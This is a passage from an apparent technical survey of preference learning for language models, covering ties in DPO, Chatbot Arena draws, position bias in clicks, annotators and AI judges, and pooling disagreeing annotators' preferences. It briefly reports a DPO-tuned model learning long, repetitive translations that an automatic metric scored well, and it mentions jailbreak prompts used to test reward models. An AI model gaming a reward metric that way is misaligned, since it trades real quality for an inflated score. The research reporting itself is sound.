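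Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response recorded as the winner, lowered performance on all three tasks and kept the tuned models closer to the reference policy. DPO's derivation explains the second effect, because if people would split evenly between two responses, tuning should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions also stayed closer to the reference policy but did not lose performance. With β at 0.3, ordinary DPO trained on both tied and untied pairs beat human-written summaries 58.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the Rao–Kupper version and 68.8% for Davidson's.

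Chen and colleagues checked whether the tied summaries really were ties by swapping the winner and loser in every tied pair and retraining with ordinary DPO. The win rate rose slightly, to 60.9%. This difference means little with only 256 test summaries, and a negligible difference is what one would expect if the recorded winners of tied pairs were arbitrary.

The new versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they moved less from the reference policy, which has some value in itself. On the Chinese–English task, the model that moved furthest was an ordinary DPO model trained on clear pairs, and it was the only one that learned to produce long, repetitive translations that BLEURT scored well.

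Dropping ties had another drawback, which the performance figures don't show. Chen and colleagues measured the score gaps on 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs that no model had trained on. The table shows the average gap and its standard deviation with β at 0.1. A positive gap means the model favoured the translation that BLEURT scored higher.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
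| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The DPO model trained only on clear pairs had an average gap near zero on tied pairs, but a typical individual gap was around 13 in either direction. A gap of 13 implies odds of more than 400,000 to one, so the model assigned near-certainty to one of two equally good translations, and which one it favored was close to random. Every pair in its training data had a clear winner, so nothing in the loss discouraged large gaps between near-equals. A developer who discards ties to avoid teaching false preferences may therefore still end up with a model that has them.

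These ties came from automatic scores rather than from human annotators. Chen and colleagues note that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed at the time, and that annotation guidelines usually excluded ties.

### Later methods that learn from ties

Guo and colleagues also built Rao and Kupper's model into DPO, with α at 0.5, and tested it on human-judged conversations from Chatbot Arena. Training on data with 17% ties instead of none lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs from 77.5% to 76.3%, but raised their version's from 76.8% to 78.5%. On UltraFeedback, where a tie meant that an AI had given both responses the same score, training on 20% ties lowered the accuracy of both methods. These are single runs with differences of one or two points, so they offer only modest support for learning from human ties.

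Liu and colleagues calculated how much half-wins distort the scores if Rao and Kupper's model is true. Every gap between scores shrinks, but never by more than log((1 + ν²) / 2ν). With ν at 5, the value that worked best in their tests, the limit is 0.96. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.58 and a true gap of 6 to 5.05, so small gaps lose a much larger share of their size. For datasets without ties, they correct this during training by working backwards from each learned gap to the true one. Two AI judges preferred a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way over ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

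Liu and colleagues also used two language models to look for ties among more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's preference data. Given the same instructions, Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on the judge. When they increased the share of tied pairs in the training data, the tie-aware version of DPO improved relative to ordinary DPO, but it did less well with Qwen2's labels. They suspect that Qwen2 labeled too many pairs as ties.

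In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) say they trained a reward model for generated video with a Bradley–Terry loss that allows ties, but the overall training formula in the paper contains only terms for wins.

A developer can also create ties on purpose. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred response and change only a feature that should not matter, such as its length. They add the original and the altered version to the training data as a tie, with each equally likely to appear as the winner. A model that has learned to favour long answers scores the longer version higher, and training on the tie shrinks that gap.

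If the model already scores both options equally, such a tie has no effect, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties most likely to change the model. One way to do this with little computation is to pick those with the largest score gaps. In tests that included large language models, selected ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

The same method could reduce the weight given to spelling in the painkiller example. A developer would label A and B, and all other pairs that differ only in a typo, as ties regardless of what annotators said. The labels would then reflect the developer's own judgment that spelling has no value, which is too strong if users care about it a little.

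### Draws in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has collected tie votes from people on a large scale. Users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and either pick the better response or declare a tie. The site uses these votes to rate the chatbots, and a tie moves the two ratings closer together.

Ameli and colleagues fitted both classical models to the site's data, treating each chatbot as a competitor with a single score. When they used one tie constant for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. They then gave each pair its own constant, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot, and the errors fell by a factor of about 100. How often two chatbots tie therefore depends on more than the difference between their scores.

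Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, asked whether a draw means that two chatbots are equally good. They used three sets of battles: 106,000 between text chatbots, 24,000 between search assistants and 30,000 between models that answer questions about images. Between 30% and 40% were draws. They went through each set in order, predicting every result from the current ratings before updating them. They did this with four rating systems, including the Elo system from chess and an online version of the Bradley–Terry model.

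Predictions improved when draws no longer changed the ratings, even though the test still included draws. The average relative improvement ranged from 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system. The absolute gains were small; with the Bradley–Terry ratings, for example, accuracy on the search battles rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the benefit came from ignoring draws.

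Counting draws as half-wins could do harm in this way if draws had little to do with the ratings. Suppose a third of battles end in a draw regardless of which chatbots are compared, and one chatbot wins 75% of the rest. Splitting the draws reduces its advantage from 3:1 to 2:1, and the estimated rating gap falls from 1.10 to 0.69.

Tang and colleagues then looked for what does predict a draw. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the chatbots' ratings hardly mattered. Even in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

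In both classical models, the tie rate depends only on the score gap and one constant, and it is highest when the scores are equal. This seems to be wrong for chatbots. Tang and colleagues have less evidence for their alternative, that draws depend on the question, because most other levels of difficulty and subjectivity had no clear effect on draws. But easy questions would naturally explain why a strong chatbot and a weak one often draw, since both get them right.

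That explanation also limits what we can conclude from the result about training. A chatbot's rating is an average over many questions, while a reward model scores individual responses. Two chatbots with very different ratings can give nearly identical responses to an easy question, so response scores could still be close whenever users declare a draw.

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, provide some evidence that they are. They analysed about 5,000 battles between search assistants by listing the facts a good answer should contain and checking how many each response included. In battles that users called a tie, the differences between the two responses clustered around zero, but the relationship was loose. They tried several cut-offs for calling two responses equal on facts, and chose the one that came closest to splitting users' ties evenly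 into those where the first response had more facts, those where the second did, and those where neither did. With that cut-off, one response still had noticeably more of the relevant facts in roughly two-thirds of the ties, so users were evidently responding to something else as well.

### What a judge may mean by a tie

The sixty annotators who called A and B a tie didn't care which answer they received, which is different from believing the two are equally good. Most of them would probably agree that A is better written. None of the treatments can distinguish indifference from a judgment of equal quality, because both are labeled as a tie. Half-wins and the two classical models with fixed constants move the scores together in either case. That is fine if the reward is supposed to represent what people want, but it loses a small real difference if the reward is supposed to represent quality.

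The annotators who couldn't judge the dose called B and C a tie because they lacked medical knowledge, even though the difference between the two is enormous. Rao and Kupper instead designed their model for judges who can't tell two options apart because the difference is too small to perceive. Dropping ties handles the annotators' case better than a fixed threshold does. Llama 2's lowest rating, "negligibly better/unsure", covered both ignorance and near-equality, so the loss had to treat them alike.

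A ranking model can also produce a tie when it has too few comparisons to rank two players. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) learns from the data how score gaps translate into win probabilities instead of assuming a logistic curve. The learned curve can be flat at 50%, which allows exact ties in such cases. These ties reflect the available evidence, not how anyone judged the pair.

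Users of Chatbot Arena's search version can choose between two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". The methods in this section would either drop both kinds or train on them in the same way. Two responses that recommend dangerous doses could tie at a high score as easily as at a low one, because the loss depends only on the gap between their scores. To use the "both bad" label, a developer would need a loss that measures each response against a fixed standard.

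Philosophers have also studied cases where neither option is better but the two are not equally good. For example, a user might ask for help replying to an estranged father, and the model might offer one frank draft and one gentle draft. Many people would say that neither is better. Correcting a typo in the frank draft would improve it, but few people would say that this makes it better than the gentle one. If the original drafts had been equally good, the corrected frank draft should be better than the gentle one.

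In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. On his account, two such options can't be ranked against each other, so reason doesn't settle the choice between them. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the options can be compared, but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par".

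Chang's argument starts from the claim that Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless painter. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one small improvement could make a painter impossible to compare with Mozart, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even if neither was more creative and they weren't exactly equal. John Broome has offered another explanation, that "better than" is vague and that in such cases it is indeterminate which option is better.

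No model that gives each response one number can represent incommensurability or parity, because for any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. Developers could also test the prediction of such a model with a single tie constant that, if the frank and gentle drafts have equal scores, the corrected frank draft must beat both equally often. People who think like Raz or Chang would usually prefer the corrected draft to the uncorrected frank one but still call it a tie with the gentle one.

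A separate tie constant for each pair, like the one Ameli and colleagues gave each pair of chatbots, could reproduce those votes. It would make ties more common between frank and gentle drafts, while the scores still placed the corrected frank draft above the gentle one. The votes alone would not prove Raz or Chang right, because people also find it harder to notice a small improvement when two texts differ in many other ways.

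Once a language model trains on the scores, they matter more than the votes. Suppose correcting the typo is worth 0.41, the score gap from counting ties as half-wins, and the reference policy gives the corrected frank draft and the gentle draft equal probability. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would write the frank draft about 58 times as often as the gentle one, so the typo would have determined how the user addresses their father.

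## Position bias in clicks, annotators and AI judges

An annotator who has to choose between two answers and can't tell which is better may pick the first. The dataset then contains a win that has nothing to do with the content of either answer. Search researchers met this problem earlier, since people click on highly ranked results partly because of their position.

### Clicks and the examination model

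Ranking SVM treated a clicked result as preferred to a skipped one above it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that this rule can only produce preferences that contradict the displayed order, so a ranker trained on them tends to reverse the list. Counting every click as a sign of relevance instead favours whatever the engine already ranked first.

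Results near the top of a search page have an advantage for two reasons. Eye-tracking studies found that people are more likely to look at them. People also show trust bias, in which a result seems more relevant because the search engine ranked it highly.

The examination model describes the first habit. A user clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and the chance that they look depends only on its position:

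P(click) = P(user examines the position) × P(user finds the result relevant).

Researchers call the chance that a person looks at a given position its propensity. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the propensity of its position. Suppose 1,000 people search for the safe dose of a painkiller. Everyone looks at the first result and a quarter of them look at the fourth, so each click on the fourth result counts as four clicks.

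| Result | Propensity | Share who would find it relevant | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 30% | 300 | 300 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 60% | 150 | 600 |

The raw clicks favour the first result by two to one, and the weighted clicks favour the fourth by the same ratio. The correction works because the expected number of clicks is users × propensity × relevance, so dividing by the propensity leaves users × relevance. Joachims and colleagues prove that a ranking loss built from weighted clicks equals, on average, the loss calculated from every user's judgment. The proof requires users to have some chance of examining every relevant result. The loss only adds up the positions of relevant results, so nobody has to work out why a result got no click.

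Weighted clicks are noisy, though, because a click at a position that only one user in fifty looks at counts fifty times. In simulations with graded search data, ordinary Ranking SVM beat the weighted version when clicks were scarce. With more clicks, the ordinary version hardly improved, while the weighted version approached the performance of a ranker trained on the human grades. Setting a minimum propensity helped when there was little data. Underestimating small propensities could do harm, while overestimating them was tolerable.

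Real users also click on irrelevant results by mistake. If these mistakes are equally common at every position, they shrink the measured difference between any two rankers by a constant factor without reversing it. That is enough for sorting search results, but preference tuning also depends on the sizes of the differences.

### Finding the propensities

To estimate propensities, Joachims and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. Before each page appeared, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. Because the same document appeared in different positions, its relevance cancelled out when they compared its click rates. After smoothing, the lowest propensity was about 0.12, meaning the least visible position was about an eighth as likely to be seen as the top one. They report that rankings learned with weights based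 on these propensities substantially improved the engine's results.

Shuffling the whole page is simpler. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, explain that random order gives every position the same average relevance, so click rates are proportional to the propensities. But shuffling also puts bad results at the top, and developers have to repeat the experiment whenever users' habits change. Their alternative uses ordinary clicks to train a model of propensity and a model of relevance at the same time, each learning from clicks divided by the other's estimates. They prove that this gives correct estimates under certain conditions.

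These methods correct one clicked document at a time. *Unbiased LambdaMART* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the correction to pairwise losses, which treat a clicked document as better than an unclicked one. It gives each position two ratios, one linking clicks to relevance and the other linking missing clicks to irrelevance. It then divides each pair's loss by the first ratio for the clicked document's position and by the second ratio for the unclicked document's position. On a public benchmark, this improved the quality of the top result by 3–4%.

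The assumption that the second ratio depends only on position is shaky, because under the examination model it also depends on the document's relevance. At a position that a quarter of users examine, the ratio is about 2.1 for a document that 60% of users would find relevant and 1.1 for one that 10% would. The extension to pairs is therefore less rigorous than the original correction.

*To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) compared methods that correct for bias in logged clicks with methods that change the displayed ranking while they learn. The correction methods could perform best when there was little bias or noise, but with more of either they could make the results worse for users. Changing the display was much more robust, even though the comparison favored the correction methods by giving them the true propensities.

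One of the methods that change the display weights each observed preference based on how likely the ranker was to show the two documents in the opposite order. On average, its updates move every pair in the direction users prefer. The proof covers only the direction, and the size of the update need not match the strength of the preference.

### What random order fixes

Annotation projects usually counter position bias by showing each pair of answers in random order, since this doesn't inconvenience anyone. Shuffling a search engine's results, by contrast, annoys its users.

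Suppose that position alone decides a share s of the judgments, and that a share p of the remaining judgments favour A. Since A appears first half the time, it wins half of the position-based judgments:

observed share for A = (1 − s) × p + s/2.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed share − ½ = (1 − s) × (p − ½).

The majority shrinks but does not reverse. If position decides 20% of the judgments, even a unanimous preference appears as 90%, which limits the score gap to 2.20. The result is the same whether the position-based choices all go to the first answer or are split evenly between the two answers. With an even split, the first answer wins exactly half the time, so a check for a favoured position would not detect the problem.

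If answer order isn't randomised, position bias can reverse the majority preference. Suppose A always appears first, 80% of judgments are based on content, and 60% of those favour B. The other 20% of judgments go to the first answer out of habit. A then wins 0.8 × 40% + 20%, or 52%, of all judgments.

The shrinkage affects the three main pairwise losses differently. Under IPO, every gap shrinks by a fifth, so the proportions between gaps stay the same. Under the hinge loss, a gap changes only if the majority was unanimous, because the size of any smaller majority has no effect. Under the logistic loss, the shrinkage is equivalent to 10% label smoothing, because when the order is random and position decides a fifth of the judgments, one record in ten is in effect reversed. Large gaps therefore shrink much more than small ones.

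Label smoothing assumes the same error rate for every pair, but judges probably rely on position more for some pairs than for others. In the painkiller example, they would rarely need position to choose between A and B, because anyone can see the typo. But if the four-fifths of annotators who don't recognise the dangerous dose pick whichever answer comes first, B beats C 60% of the time when the order is random, the same as if they had guessed.

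Recording the order would expose the problem. B would win 100% of the comparisons in which it came first and 20% of those in which it came second. A developer who saw only the overall win rate of 60% would interpret it as a weak preference for B.

### Davidson and Beaver's order effect

Another approach is to include the order in the model of how people choose. Davidson and Beaver did this in 1977, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* illustrates their idea with taste tests, in which people may prefer a sample because they tried it first. The same formula describes home advantage in sport. The first item's Bradley–Terry strength is multiplied by a constant γ, so in terms of scores

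P(first item wins) = σ(score gap + δ), with δ = log γ.

Here the gap is the first item's score minus the second's. If γ is 1.5, the first of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time.

If A would win 90% of the time without an order effect and γ is 1.5, A wins 93.1% of comparisons when it comes first and 85.7% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.60 and 1.79. Their average, 2.20, is the correct gap, and half their difference, 0.41, is δ. Ignoring the order means averaging the percentages instead, which gives 89.4% and a gap of 2.13.

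The table compares two kinds of position bias when the order is random and the developer trains with the plain logistic loss. In both cases, the first of two equal answers wins 60% of the time.

| Share preferring A without position bias | Correct gap | Gap if a fifth of judgments always go to the first answer | Gap with an order effect of γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 2.13 |
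| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 4.52 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.20 | infinite |

An order effect does little damage when the judge reads the answers, because a strong preference outweighs it. A judge who isn't reading them will pick the first one however bad it is. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to look at pairs where one answer is obviously better and check how often that answer loses when it comes second.

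The order term can be added to the loss of a reward model or DPO. If the preferred answer came first, the loss is −log σ(score gap + δ), and if it came second, the loss is −log σ(score gap − δ). When judges favour the first position, a win from second place has a target margin of δ, in the same form as the margins in Llama 2. To estimate δ, the developer needs data in which the order varies. If answer A always came before answer B, the choices would determine only the sum of A's score gap over B and δ.

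In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) asked a language model to compare pairs of items such as cover letters, name the features on which each pair differed, and say which item was stronger on each feature. To address position bias, they both randomised the order within each pair and included an order term in their model of the choices. With the order randomised, the scores were almost the same whether all features shared one order term or each had its own.

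Some statisticians have questioned the form of the term. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) compares multiplying the first item's strength with adding a fixed amount to it, and argues for multiplication partly because the size of the effect then doesn't depend on the items' strength. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) treats this constancy as a limitation, since order could matter more between strong competitors than between weak ones. For language models, order might matter more between two long, expert answers than between two short, poor ones.

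### From clicks to paid annotators

Much of what researchers know about clicks doesn't apply directly to annotators. Someone searching the web may never see the tenth result, but an annotator has two answers on the screen and is paid to read both. Annotators also have less reason for trust bias, because no search engine has ranked the first answer higher. They can still get tired, skim the second answer, or settle on the first before reading the second.

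Inverse propensity weighting also loses its main purpose when the order is random, because each answer is equally likely to appear in either position and weighting by position would favour neither. The examination model, a related idea from click research, could still help. In that model, a click means that the user looked at the result. An annotator could choose the first answer without reading the second, so a win for the second answer is better evidence that they read it.

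Suppose position-based choices always go to the first answer. When A comes second, it wins (1 − s) × p of the comparisons, and when B comes second, it wins (1 − s) × (1 − p). The ratio of these win rates is p to 1 − p, so training only on wins from second place would recover the correct score gap, even without knowing s. This would discard more than half the data, and it would fail with judges who favour the second answer.

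It's harder to say how strong the bias is among annotators, because two recent datasets that seem to offer evidence don't settle the matter. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that human choices split almost exactly evenly between the first and second answers. But the pairs came from existing datasets, and Wedgwood and colleagues assigned the positions at random after people had voted, so the split would have been even however biased the voters were.

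*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgments of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. This would be evidence of a first-place bias if each model's answers were equally likely to appear as A. But the five models that produced the answers differed in quality, so the same figures could arise without any bias if the better models' answers appeared as A more often.

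A proper test would show the same pair in one order to some annotators and in the reverse order to others. Showing both orders to the same person is less reliable, since they may remember their first choice.

### AI judges that prefer the first or second answer

Researchers can easily show an AI judge a pair of answers in both orders, because each request is independent of the last. Mikhailov and colleagues did this with twelve language models, which could also declare a tie. On average, the models chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of cases, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%.

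| Judge | First position won both times | Second position won both times | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

In the remaining cases, the judge called a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other. The bias was much smaller in the stronger models, and GPT-5 leaned towards the second answer. The preference for the first position was strongest when judges assessed relevance and weakest when they assessed how natural an answer sounded, and it was stronger in English than in Hindi.

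Qwen3-32B is the hardest case to correct. Almost a third of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, but it favoured the two positions about equally, so an order term fitted to its choices would be close to zero and correct almost nothing. The verdicts decided by position would still shrink the score gaps.

Wedgwood and colleagues showed 27,734 pairs of answers in random order to three more recent models, which had to pick a winner, and all three chose the second answer more often. Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose it 52.1% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. If the excess over one half comes from choices based on position, then position decided at least 22% of Claude's judgments. The share would be higher if Claude sometimes chose the first answer for its position, because those choices would offset some of the excess. Even if everyone preferred the same answer,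 Claude would then pick it at most 89% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4 had shown almost no preference for either position in the other experiment. The experiments used different model versions, instructions and questions, so the change has many possible causes. One is the lack of a tie option, which forces a judge to choose between answers it would otherwise rate as equal. Wedgwood and colleagues had also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, which probably made the choices harder.

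The shrinkage is visible in experiments that asked five models to choose between a human-written description and a model-written one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 27 runs that recorded positions and showed each pair in both orders. The first description won between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. At 40%, a unanimous preference looks like an 80% majority, which limits the score gap to 1.39.

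Removing the items that position had decided changed the share choosing the model's text by an average of 14.5 percentage points, and by up to 42. Żatuchin describes the bias's overall effect as compression towards one half, as the formula for random order predicts. The bias was also unstable. GPT-3.5 chose the first description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day, so an order term estimated from one run would have been badly wrong for the other.

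Developers who use AI judges can have the judge compare each pair in both orders, then either average the two verdicts or treat a reversal as a tie, which brings the problems that ties cause. Averaging removes the advantage of either position but does not correct the shrinkage of measured preferences toward 50–50. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer gives every pair an even split.

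A judge can also score each answer separately, so that neither comes first. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with human preferences, using ten language models on up to three tasks each. The separate scores agreed with people more often in all 28 comparisons, even though the pairwise verdicts were averaged over both orders. For example, GPT-4 agreed with people about which answer was less harmful 79.1% of the time when it scored answers separately and 55.6% when it compared them. Position bias may explain part of the difference, but the study didn't measure how much. Whatever the cause, Shah and colleagues' finding that people judge more accurately by comparing than by scoring may not hold for language models.

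### Reward models and lists of options

An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't favor a response for coming first. But the order of options within the prompt can still influence its scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models multiple-choice questions and varied the position of the correct answer. An unbiased model would identify the correct answer equally often in every position.

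All five models showed some bias. When the options formed part of an ordinary sentence, four models were generally more accurate if the correct answer came first. The fifth, an older model called DeBERTa, was more accurate if the correct answer came last, by 37 percentage points on school mathematics problems. Even a model that led a major reward-model benchmark had a 24-point difference in accuracy between first and last place on those problems, though it had none on a broader set of reasoning tasks.

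Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias without retraining the models. They took the average difference between a model's internal activations when the correct answer came first and when it came last, and subtracted this direction before the model calculated its score. This reduced DeBERTa's 37-point difference to 9 points, but the benchmark leader's fell only from 24 to 19. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

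These experiments don't show that biased annotators caused the problem. A reward model may have inherited the bias from the language model it was built on, and annotators' preference for the first response differs from a preference for the first option in a question. Fein and colleagues also didn't test whether a language model trained on these rewards would learn to favour the first option.

### What training could pass on

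An ordinary reward model and DPO process the two responses separately, with no record of which one the annotator saw first, so neither can learn directly from the labels to prefer the first answer. If the order was random, the position-based choices are noise, and the tuned model stays closer to the reference policy than the judges' content-based preferences would warrant. This could help where votes would otherwise be unanimous, because it prevents infinite score gaps. The noise does harm when it is uneven, for example when annotators fall back on position to judge doses but not to judge spelling.

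If the order wasn't random, the reward model could learn to reward any feature that was more common in the favoured position. Suppose a company always shows its new model's answer before its old model's. The answers are equally good, but judges choose the first out of habit a fifth of the time and split the rest evenly, so the new model wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model could attribute those wins to the new model's phrasing or layout and give that style a reward advantage of 0.41. Tuning with a small β would then greatly magnify that advantage.

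Generative reward models like the ones NVIDIA uses can read both responses in a single prompt, so they can learn to favour a position. If their training labels came from judges who favoured the first answer, randomising the order wouldn't remove this bias, because the first answer would still win too often. A developer could balance the data by including every pair in both orders with the same response marked as the winner. Position would then no longer predict the winner, but about half of the labels that judges chose by position would still be wrong.

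## One reward function for annotators who disagree

Using careful judges and showing responses in random order reduce the noise in the labels, but annotators would still disagree because they want different things. Ordinary reward models and DPO combine everyone's judgments into one score per response.

Suppose a user asks what to expect after a serious diagnosis. A blunt answer opens with survival statistics, while a tactful one offers to share them. Sixty percent of annotators slightly prefer the blunt answer, and the rest strongly prefer the tactful one. The table gives each answer's value, or utility, on a common scale from 0 to 1.

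| Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Tactful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

If everyone picks the answer they prefer, the dataset will contain 60 wins for the blunt answer and 40 for the tactful one. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the ideal policy would write the blunt answer 58 times as often as the tactful one, even though the tactful answer has the higher average utility.

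The same records could come from annotators whose strengths of preference are reversed. If the majority values the blunt answer at 0.9 and the tactful one at 0.1, and the minority values them at 0.5 and 0.6, the blunt answer averages 0.74 and the tactful one 0.30, so the blunt answer is now the better choice. A different pairwise loss wouldn't help, because the records contain only the 60–40 split.

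In practice people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and these lapses reveal something about strength. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(a person picks the blunt answer) = σ(k × (their utility for blunt − their utility for tactful)),

where k measures how consistently people choose. In the original example, with k at 5, people in the majority pick the blunt answer only 62% of the time, while those in the minority pick the tactful one 98% of the time. The blunt answer's share of all comparisons falls to 38%, so the pooled records favour the better answer.

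Even when annotators choose noisily, a majority's slight preference can outweigh a minority's strong objection. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive answer has a utility of 1 for the majority and −10 for the minority, while the alternative has a utility of 0.5 for both. With k at 1, the offensive answer wins 56% of comparisons, although its average utility is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5.

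### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises college applicants. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would slightly benefit most users but greatly harm the students who need the money.

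They proved that a reward model fitted to such pooled comparisons still ranks responses by average win rate, also called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can score each response independently. It also requires a penalty on large scores if some results are so one-sided that the scores would otherwise become infinite. The theorem covers the order of the scores but not the gaps between them.

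A response's Borda count is also the share of responses that each person considers worse than it, averaged over everyone. The gap between a person's best and worst responses is therefore the same whether they barely care or care enormously. A strong preference between two responses counts for more than a weak one only if the person ranks more of the other responses between them.

This does no harm in one important case. Suppose each person's utility for a response is the population average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda order then matches the order of average utilities, under a mild condition on the distribution. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always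 recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, for the same reason that the two versions of the diagnosis example are indistinguishable.

### When the Borda winner loses a majority vote

One of their proofs uses three responses, which could be answers to a technical question. The expert answer is excellent for the 60% of people who can follow it and useless to everyone else. The plain answer is fairly good for nearly everyone, and the short answer is mediocre for everyone.

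| Answer | Utility to 60% | Utility to 30% | Utility to 10% | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Plain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

The expert answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority vote against every rival. It also has by far the highest average utility. But the plain answer beats the short one 90% of the time, which gives it the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks it first.

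The ranking also depends on which pairs people compared. The best-fitting scores for three datasets drawn from the same population are as follows.

| Pairs in the data | Expert answer's score minus plain answer's |
|---|---|
| All three pairs, equally often | −0.15 |
| Expert–plain and expert–short only | +0.41 |
| Expert–short and plain–short only | −1.79 |

In the last row, nobody compared the expert and plain answers directly, so the model's ranking of them depends on how each did against the short one. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the expert and plain answers equal probability, the tuned model would write the plain answer about 60 million times as often as the expert one.

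Gölz and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena's rankings have the same weakness, because the site shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others.

Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 60% who love the expert answer claim to prefer the short answer to the plain one. This lowers the plain answer's average win rate to 35% and raises the short answer's to 55%, so the expert answer wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known property of the Borda count.

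A developer could apply other voting rules to the same data, such as choosing the response that wins the most pairwise majority votes. But among rules that give a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking, only the Borda count and its rescalings can be computed from pairwise win rates alone.

### Helpful and harmless in one dataset

Hidden context can also come from the annotators' instructions. In Anthropic's preference data, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets doesn't receive the standard as an input, though the prompt is often enough to predict it. To remove this cue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

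They tested the resulting reward models on 187 jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with a safe response and a harmful one. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

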